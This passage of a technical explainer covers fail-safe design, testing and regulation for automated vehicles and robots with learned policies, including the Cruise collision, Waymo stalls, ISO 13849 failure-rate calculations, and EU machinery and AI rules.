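Higher test speeds make detection much harder. With a 0.3-second response and 8 m/s² braking, a car needs 11 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 38 metres from 80 km/h, so the system has to confirm the obstacle from more than three times as far away. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) also has two tests for false activation. The car must not brake hard when it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars.

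On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, the brakes did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Despite that title, the extension is only a proposal, with 60 days for public comment, so the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

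Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd while the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars. NHTSA's test results are a good reason to give manufacturers more time for the hardest tests, but a weaker reason to postpone the whole standard, because the reported problems are at high speed and in the dark. A staged deadline could require daytime braking at city speeds first.

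In the EU, all new cars have needed automatic braking for other vehicles since July 2024 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### Where to end the trip

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, perhaps because it has lost a sensor or snow has made the road unsuitable, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state in which it waits for help. The new UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance to those rules, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The vehicle could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

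| Where the car stops | Example | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 7 seconds from 100 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² | One brake system, enough steering to stay in the lane, a simple backup computer, power for the lights |
| On the shoulder | 25 seconds, including a lane change | Brakes, full steering, side and rear sensors, a computer that can plan a lane change |
| At a safer place | 3 minutes for 3 km at 60 km/h | Everything needed for slow driving, and a backup that can still stop the car if a second part fails |

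Stopping in the lane needs the least equipment, so it suits a car whose main computer or steering has failed. But it is dangerous on a dark motorway. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 136 metres to stop, which is further than dipped headlights reach.

Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, provided its sensors can confirm a gap in the next lane and a free shoulder. In a city, the space beside the kerb may be a cycle lane or the entrance to a fire station. Continuing to drive suits minor faults, such as a dirty camera when others cover the same view, but the car has to rely on its remaining equipment for longer. If the backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails is about one in 5 million during a 7-second stop and one in 200,000 during a 3-minute drive.

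### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

Driverless cars can't rely on a person to press the brake pedal when the electronics fail, so two separate units should each be able to build brake pressure. If the backup works on only two wheels and halves the deceleration from 8 to 4 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h doubles to 24 metres. A car relying on such a backup should slow down at once, even if it continues to a safer place. An electric parking brake can hold the car once it has stopped, but it usually acts only on the rear wheels and is a poor substitute for the main brakes at speed.

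A common backup for steering is a motor with two sets of windings, each with its own electronics. If one set fails, the other may provide only half the turning force, which is enough for a gentle lane change at speed but possibly not for parking. A car can also steer a little by braking the wheels on one side, which might keep it in a straight lane during a short stop but isn't precise enough for pulling over.

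The two brake units need separate power supplies, and so do the two steering circuits. Otherwise one blown fuse could disable both the brakes and their backup. The second supply has to last for the longest planned manoeuvre and then keep the hazard lights, doors and radio link working while the passengers wait.

The main computer can send a backup computer a new stopping path several times a second, and the backup follows the latest one if the main computer freezes. Stopping from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds, and in that time a pedestrian can walk 5.6 metres and into the car's path. The backup therefore needs at least its own radar or camera so that it can see the pedestrian and brake harder than planned. To pull over, it also needs sensors that cover the side and rear.

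### The UN rules and the time to take over

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs lists the rules as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The technical regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory, including the United States, is expected to start a process to bring some or all of it into national law, or explain why it can't.

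Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, explains that the manufacturer must present structured evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of meeting one fixed performance figure. This lets designers choose between stopping in the lane and pulling over, but leaves difficult questions open. The engineering association SAE raised one in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or caused a conflict on the way. If the final text has the same gap, a car that stops in front of a fire engine could count as a success.

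If a driver is still on board, the car can prompt them to take over before it stops itself. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h since 2023. After prompting the driver, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, and it should decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may begin to stop the car at once.

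At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, so it has to steer and avoid collisions by itself throughout. The request to take over is therefore useful for a motorway exit or an approaching rain shower, but it can't stop the car from hitting a child on the road.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of a collision in San Francisco, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards.

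That evening, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street. An empty Cruise robotaxi was travelling in the next lane, about one car length behind. It had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit her.

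Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. At the robotaxi's speed of about 30 km/h, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds needs almost 7 metres to stop, so even prompt braking might not have avoided contact. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer who studied both reports, still lists among the lessons that a car should recognise and respond to a nearby accident. A car that slows when it detects a collision in the next lane hits with less force, even if it can't stop in time.

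The woman fell out of view of the lidar's object detection, and the robotaxi stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the event as a side-impact collision, for which it was programmed to clear the lane, so the car pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of staying where it was. Fortune (2024) reports that the woman was pinned between the wheels and that the car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries. According to Exponent, a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them.

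Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, in part because, at a meeting the morning after the collision, the company had not disclosed that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. It said in the recall notice that the software could try to pull over after a crash when the car should stay still, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles.

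Cruise paid for both investigations, which limits how far they can be trusted. Smith (2024), a Stanford-affiliated legal scholar, also notes that Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about GM's role. This is a reason to be careful with the account of who knew what. The technical findings are more credible because the most important one goes against Cruise's interest.

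### When the car should stay where it is

The robotaxi was correct to stop at first, but it injured the woman further when it then pulled over. Koopman criticises this kind of automatic action after a crash as too aggressive, and considers the minimal risk condition an inadequate strategy in complex situations. The weakness is treating a pull-over as safer than a stop in the lane, regardless of what has just happened.

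After a collision, a car should therefore stay still by default. It should move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or right beside it. Failing to detect anyone isn't enough, because the people most at risk may be in the sensors' blind spots. Cameras under the car would help. Checking for unusual resistance at the wheels would also help, but it can reveal a trapped person only after the car has begun to move.

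Under this default, even a scraped mirror may leave a robotaxi blocking a lane for ten minutes until someone has looked at it. On a fast road, a second vehicle may run into the stopped car. The better response there is to switch on the hazard lights, alert the police and have a person inspect the scene through the cameras at once. Human drivers accept the same delay and risk when they get out to look after a bump.

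Separating the decision to stop from the decision to move again in software also helps. The emergency brake may stop the car on weak evidence, because an unnecessary stop at city speed usually does little harm. A different function should let the car move again, and it should require stronger evidence. In the Cruise robotaxi, a single wrong classification was enough to start the car moving again.

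### Robotaxis that block the road

A car can also stay still for too long. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped and clogged intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that, at a public hearing on the disruption in March 2026, the director of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear the cars from at least four intersections and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with the company.

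On the day before the hearing, a stopped Waymo blocked a street in Austin, Texas, and an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting had to reverse and take another route. Emergency workers can disengage the driving system and move a stranded car themselves. Waymo told reporters that first responders had asked for this function and that the company doesn't want moving cars to become their job. Manual control is still a necessary backup, but paramedics can't treat patients while they are moving a car.

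Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that about a dozen more cars were stranded in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026, some with flat batteries. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that another car drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

Waiting at a dark traffic light may be a sensible minimal risk condition for one car, but a hundred cars doing so can block streets that fire engines need. Designers should therefore test how the whole fleet responds, including to a power cut or a blocked bridge that affects every car at once. Each car should also reserve enough charge to leave traffic and park, and start doing so before its charge falls below that reserve, because it can't move once the battery is flat.

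### What remote staff can and can't do

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian report that relies on other coverage. The assistants give the driving software suggestions but don't steer or brake the car. The average communication delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad.

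| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| 250 ms, plus 2 seconds for a person to understand and decide | 31 m |

The car covers most of the 31 metres while the person reacts, so even with a faster connection, remote staff couldn't prevent a collision that is a second away. They can help a stationary car by interpreting a police officer's gesture, choosing a way around a fallen tree or sending a tow truck.

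Remote staff can also be wrong. According to Blasting News, US accident investigators found that a remote assistant told a Waymo to proceed past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The car should treat remote advice as permission to try, while its own sensors and limits still apply. It should also reject advice that would break a rule it can check, such as the ban on passing a stopped school bus.

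When many cars need help at once, they have to queue. Waymo says that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that the power cut produced a backlog of these requests. If 700 cars each needed two minutes of help and 70 assistants were available, the last car would wait about 20 minutes. More staff would shorten the queue, but it is more reliable to build cars that can leave the intersection without an answer.

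In August 2025, a Waymo stopped in slow traffic near a fire on a motorway at Redwood City, and remote assistance did not get it moving, according to Blasting News. About 30 minutes after the call, a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park.

### Crash data for 2025 and 2026

Despite these failures, the best available figures suggest that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than their benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but Waymo made the comparison itself and had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report.

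The figures cover only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car blocks an ambulance. They also come from four cities, and Waymo had expanded to 15 by August 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations for which they have no planned response.

A record of 56.7 million miles is also too short to show much about the rarest accidents. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be involved in fewer than one death on average over that distance. If a fault like Cruise's caused one serious injury every 100 million miles, a fleet with that fault would still have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without causing such an injury.

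## Testing and certifying the fail-safe

Crash statistics such as Waymo's accumulate only after people have begun to share the road with the cars. Engineers have to show that a fail-safe works before anyone depends on it, so they combine a calculation from component data with measurements and deliberate faults. They work in this order:

1. List the hazards, including those during cleaning, maintenance and restart, and define the safety functions that reduce them.
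2. Assign each safety function a required performance level.
3. Calculate its PFHd and compare the result with that level.
4. Measure the stop under the worst permitted conditions and compare it with the separation distance.
5. Inject faults and check that the machine still reaches its safe state.
6. Repeat the affected steps after any change to the machine, its software or its surroundings.

### Setting the required level

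Pilz (2025) starts with a risk assessment for each danger zone, because one machine can crush a hand on one side and only bruise a shoulder on the other. The failure rates in this table are Certifico's ranges, and the last column shows one typical combination of severity, exposure and avoidability for each ISO 13849-1 level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | A hazard that requires it |
|---|---|---|
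| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Slight injury, rare exposure, hard to avoid |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Serious injury, rare exposure, avoidable |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Serious injury, frequent exposure, avoidable |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid |

A learned policy can raise the required level. Workers can often dodge an arm that repeats the same movement all day, but not one that suddenly turns towards them. Unless the arm is very slow, the designer should assume that people can't avoid it, which raises the required level for a frequent, serious hazard from d to e. If a standard for the specific machine sets a level, the designer starts from that level instead.

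### An emergency stop in numbers

Ding and colleagues reproduce a Siemens calculation for a conventional emergency stop, in which a button signals a safety controller and two contactors cut power to the motor. Engineers can calculate the failure rate with ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, a parallel standard that uses safety integrity levels. The table gives dangerous failures per billion hours.

| Part of the chain | Components | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
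|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Decision | Input module (1.00), controller (2.00), output module (2.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.4 | 12.4 |

The engineer adds the three rates because a dangerous failure in any part disables the whole function. Under ISO 13849-1, the rates are 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰, 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. They add up to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of continuous running. That is lower than the range for level e, the highest grade.

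The contactors' calculated failure rate is five times higher under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1, although the hardware is the same. The decision stage accounts for about two thirds of the failures under ISO 13849-1, while the contactors account for more than half under IEC 62061. Both totals support the highest level this chain needs, so a PFHd is useful only for its order of magnitude.

These values apply only to the components in the example, so another cell needs its own. Nobody can complete the sum for the Siemens humanoid cell, because the failure rate for the reaction is missing.

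A low PFHd also doesn't rule out mistakes in design or installation. If an electrician connects the button to the wrong robot, or the designer places the light curtain too close to the hazard, someone can get hurt even though every component works. Testers have to find such mistakes through the measurements and fault tests.

### Redundancy, diagnostics and common causes

A manual from Wieland Electric, a maker of safety controllers, describes three versions of an emergency stop. The version with one channel reaches performance level c, the one with two channels reaches level d, and the one with two channels and short-circuit detection reaches level e.

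If a stop button has only one contact, it stops working when that contact sticks shut. A second contact with its own wire can still signal the stop. But if a forklift crushes the cable and joins the two wires, one closed contact can supply both inputs, and the backup is lost without anyone noticing. The controller can detect this fault by sending short test pulses down the wires at different times. If a pulse meant for one wire arrives on the other, the controller stops the machine.

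Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect. It is at least 99% for the button and the contactors in the Siemens example. Each contactor typically has a small auxiliary contact that moves with the main ones. If the controller switches a contactor off and the auxiliary contact doesn't change, the main contacts have probably welded together. The other contactor has already cut the power by then, and the controller prevents the machine from restarting.

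Redundancy helps less when one event can disable both channels. A short circuit in the motor could weld both contactors, and heat in the cabinet ages both. The Siemens calculation under IEC 62061 uses a conservative estimate that 10% of dangerous failures have such a common cause.

If nearly all of the 7.3 failures per billion hours come from that 10%, a single contactor fails dangerously about 73 times per billion hours. If the contactors only failed independently, and a monthly test found every welded contact, both would be welded at once only about 0.004 times per billion hours. Common causes therefore produce almost 2,000 times as many double failures as coincidence does. A third contactor of the same type would hardly help, though a different type of switch might.

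ISO 13849-1 uses a points table to score measures against common-cause failures, with a pass mark of 65. Festo lists 35 points for protection against environmental influences, 20 for diversity, 20 for design, 15 for separation, and 5 each for analysis and training. Two identical contactors side by side in one cabinet can score exactly 65 if the designer takes every measure except diversity and separation, so a design can pass even if its channels are neither different nor separate.

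### Measuring the stop

The measurement has to cover the whole interval T in the separation-distance formula. A test device interrupts the light curtain and records the moment. A high-speed camera, or a thin cable that unwinds from a measuring drum as the arm moves, records when the robot's hand comes to rest. Ding and colleagues planned to align the controller's records with the video on a shared clock, so that the delay at each stage could be measured separately. At 240 frames a second, the video times the stop to within about 4 milliseconds, in which a person walks about 7 millimetres.

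The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 described testing an arm's stops at a third, two thirds and all of its maximum speed, load and reach. That makes 27 combinations for each joint, or 270 stops if the tester records ten at each combination. The manufacturer can run these tests once for each robot model. The company that builds the cell then mainly needs to measure the worst combinations with its own gripper and parts.

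| Machine | Load | Speed | Position or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Gripper with the heaviest part | Highest speed the safety functions allow | Fully extended and moving downwards |
| Mobile robot | Full, then empty | Highest speed, straight and in a turn | Steepest permitted slope, most slippery floor |
| Humanoid | Heaviest load, held in front | Fastest permitted walk | One foot in the air, on every type of floor |
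| Drone | Heaviest payload | Highest speed over the ground | Strongest permitted tailwind |
| Car | Full, then empty | Several speeds up to the limit | Wet road, downhill |

A test program should produce these movements, because the learned policy might not produce the worst one during the test. The tester should also repeat the stops with hot brakes, because a robot may brake less well after frequent stops than after standing idle.

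Suppose the designer of the earlier light-curtain cell calculated a T of 0.40 seconds, but the slowest measured stop takes 0.46 seconds. In the extra 0.06 seconds a person walks 96 mm. The curtain has to move back from 968 to 1,064 mm, or the robot has to run more slowly.

### Injecting faults

A normal stop test may never use the backup parts, since the first contactor cuts the power whether or not the second one works. To test the second contactor, an engineer has to disable the first.

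| Deliberate fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Disconnect one of the button's two channels | The robot stops, and the controller blocks a reset |
| Join the wires of both channels | The test pulses reveal the fault, and the robot stops |
| Bridge one contactor so that it can't cut the supply | The other contactor stops the robot, and the controller blocks a restart |
| Freeze the policy's computer | The watchdog runs out, and the robot stops |
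| Feed the safety layer an old camera image | The safety layer rejects it as out of date |
| Cut the power to the safety controller | Its outputs switch off, and the brakes close |

The engineer injects each fault while the machine is moving and everyone is out of its reach, then triggers the stop if the fault hasn't already done so. A machine that stops correctly but restarts with the fault still present fails the test, because the next fault could disable the stop.

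The engineer can also replace the learned policy with a small program that sends the worst commands it can, such as full speed towards the boundary or a sudden reversal under load. If the fail-safe handles these, it doesn't depend on the policy sending safe commands. Sending them at random times, as in the test of withdrawn permission, is useful here too.

Fault injection only covers faults that someone has thought of, and each test usually involves one fault at a time. The tests can show that a diagnostic works, but an estimate of how often the fault will occur has to come from component data.

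### What trials can prove

After a series of successful stops, the engineer can calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. If each stop fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n.

| Stops without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per stop | Testing time at 2 minutes per stop |
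|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 24 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

The first row applies to the 12 successful stops of the Siemens humanoid. The researchers' full plan of 20 to 30 trials per situation would still leave an upper bound of roughly 10 to 14% on the failure rate in each.

One failed stop in 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the engineer would need about 4,700 stops in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%. Repairing the fault changes the system, so the engineer should then start counting again.

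Even a 0.1% failure rate is high by the standards of functional safety. If a machine needs one stop a day, that rate means about 4 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range of level a. To demonstrate level e by operation alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 3,400 years for one robot, or almost three and a half years for 1,000 robots.

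The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The trials are independent.** A camera running at 30 images a second records 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same person in the same jacket, they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.
- **The trials match the workplace.** If one real stop in ten begins while a humanoid is on one foot, 3,000 random stops include only about 300 of these, and the bound for them is 1%.
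- **The system stays the same.** Brakes wear, lenses get dirty and software changes.
- **The tester counts every trial.** If someone discards a fall because "the floor was wet", the bound no longer describes the robot on a wet floor.

### Why a learned component is hard to assess

A contactor wears out in a known way, so its manufacturer can switch many samples on and off until they fail and publish a failure rate. A neural network doesn't wear out, but it may give a wrong answer every time it receives a certain kind of image, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur at a particular site. For example, a detector that works in a test hall may fail in a warehouse where people wear dark hooded coats.

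The other tools are also less effective here. Diagnostic coverage depends on recognising wrong outputs, but when a network misses a person, nothing in its output reveals the error. For redundancy, no points table shows how much the errors of two networks trained on similar images overlap. This is the main reason for the dispute over learned safety components described in the section on checking commands.

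ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, sorts uses of AI by their influence on the safety function. These range from AI that makes decisions inside the safety function to AI that designers have separated from it so that it can't affect it. The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing standards, need additional methods, or have no adequate method yet.

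The classification lets a designer avoid the hardest problem, which is showing how often a learned component fails. If an independent light curtain can stop the robot, the designer doesn't need a failure rate for the learned policy. The designer does need one when a network detects people and nothing else stops the robot, and few projects have the evidence to support it. But TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, so a manufacturer can't be certified as complying with it. The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples.

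UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that connects each claim about the machine to evidence. For the claim "the car stops for pedestrians at night", the evidence might include track tests, road data and an analysis of what happens when a headlight fails. The manufacturer also has to collect data from machines in service that could prove the argument wrong. Koopman, who studied the Cruise collision, was the standard's principal author.

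UL 4600 suits learned components because it accepts many kinds of evidence. But it doesn't specify how safe a product must be, so the result depends on the assessor's skill and independence. For a factory robot, it makes sense to combine a calculated probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd) for the conventional stop chain with a safety case for everything the calculation leaves out.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

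The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set one general reliability requirement, performance level d with redundant channels, unless a risk assessment justified another. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, such as speed monitoring and protective stops, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It has no separate method for approving a neural network as a safety function.

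In Part 1, ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a certificate for the arm doesn't cover the finished cell, which also has a gripper, parts, people and a boundary. Part 1 excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. It also doesn't apply to robots made before its publication, according to EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body. The equivalent US standard is voluntary, though The Robot Report considers compliance commercially necessary.

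The EU listed ISO 10218:2025 under the old Machinery Directive in September 2026, but the listing ends with the Directive on 20 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which also lists ISO 13855:2024, repeals the whole list on that day. The annex in the European edition, CEN's *STN EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), refers to the old Directive too. A manufacturer who sells a robot after the Directive ends should check whether the EU has listed the standard again under the new law, and with which restrictions.

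### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. Some announcements, including one reported by Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), give 14 January, the date in the original text. The EU corrected the date in July 2023, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains.

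Several requirements affect robots with learned policies:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that creates a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
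- The control system must keep a record of new safety software versions for five years after each upload.

If machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function, a notified body has to assess it. A notified body is an independent testing organisation designated by a member state. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes the rule as covering any machine learning in a safety function, but the legal wording, quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, is narrower. The rule clearly covers a detector that keeps learning at the site, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. Industry associations complained about this uncertainty. A manufacturer in doubt should ask a notified body before completing the design.

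The same associations asked the EU to postpone the AI rules by at least 24 months and the cybersecurity rules until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. European trade unions objected that independent assessment is essential where AI protects workers. The associations later dropped the request on AI and argued that the cybersecurity rules would cost more than a million euros per product platform.

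In April 2026, the European Commission expected no delay to the January 2027 date, according to draft minutes in its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). An amendment adopted in July left the date unchanged. EN 50742, the standard meant to help manufacturers meet the cybersecurity rules, was due for publication only in October 2026, which leaves them about three months to use it before the January date. Older certificates stay valid until they expire, but a product may need a supplementary one for the new AI and cybersecurity requirements.

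The minutes also record a dispute about physical boundaries in a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment. France argued that the draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, while the Regulation requires physical barriers. The group agreed that the draft needs to be brought into line with the Regulation. The outcome could affect manufacturers who want to take robots out of cages.

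### The link with the EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to AI used as a safety component in machinery. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this by moving machinery to a different part of the Act. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes.

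Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards used to do, and people can die when it fails. The concern is reasonable, since the AI-specific requirements have been delayed by up to a year from their original date of August 2027. But the Machinery Regulation's own rules, including the notified body's assessment of self-evolving safety functions, still apply from January 2027, so some requirements will be in force in the meantime.

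The amendment also clarifies that safety components include parts whose purpose is to reduce risks to people or property and parts whose failure endangers them. A learned policy that only moves boxes has no safety purpose, but its failure could endanger someone if nothing else stops the arm. An independent fail-safe therefore strengthens the argument that the policy is not a safety component, although courts and regulators have not yet tested this reading.

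### What a model update does to an earlier approval

An approval covers a particular design. After an update, how much of the approval still applies depends on whether the safety functions rely on the part that changed.

| Change | Evidence that stays valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New learned policy behind an independent fail-safe | PFHd and stopping times, if speed and load limits are unchanged | Worst-command test, approved exits, count of nuisance stops |
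| New person-detection model in a safety function | PFHd of the unchanged hardware | All detection trials, delays and the assessment of the model |
| New balance software in a humanoid | Light curtain and safety controller | Stopping times, fall tests and separation distance |
| New firmware in the safety controller | Stopping times of the brakes | Fault injection and response time |

If the policy is part of the protection, testing must start over with every new version, and a company that updates its policy every month can't make 3,000 test stops each time. The old test results don't carry over even if the new model is slightly better on average, because it may fail on images that the old one handled correctly.

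Updates can also change who is legally responsible. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk and the machine then needs new protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that plans to load its own model into a purchased robot should first settle with the manufacturer who will be responsible.

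### Signs of a weak safety case

A buyer or inspector can spot many weak safety cases without checking the mathematics:

- A certificate for a light curtain or a chip stands in for evidence about the whole chain.
- The stopping time is an average, or the document doesn't mention load, speed and floor.
- The manufacturer reports an accuracy of 99% but not how often people approach the machine.
- All trials succeeded, but nobody recorded how many there were or when they ended.
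- The emergency stop is the main protection against a fast hazard.
- The document gives no version number for the model that the testers used.
- Nobody has the task of checking the assumptions after installation.

A good safety case also states the limits of its evidence, as Ding and colleagues do for their humanoid. A buyer learns more from this than from a certificate that states no limits, because the limits show which part still needs a barrier around it.
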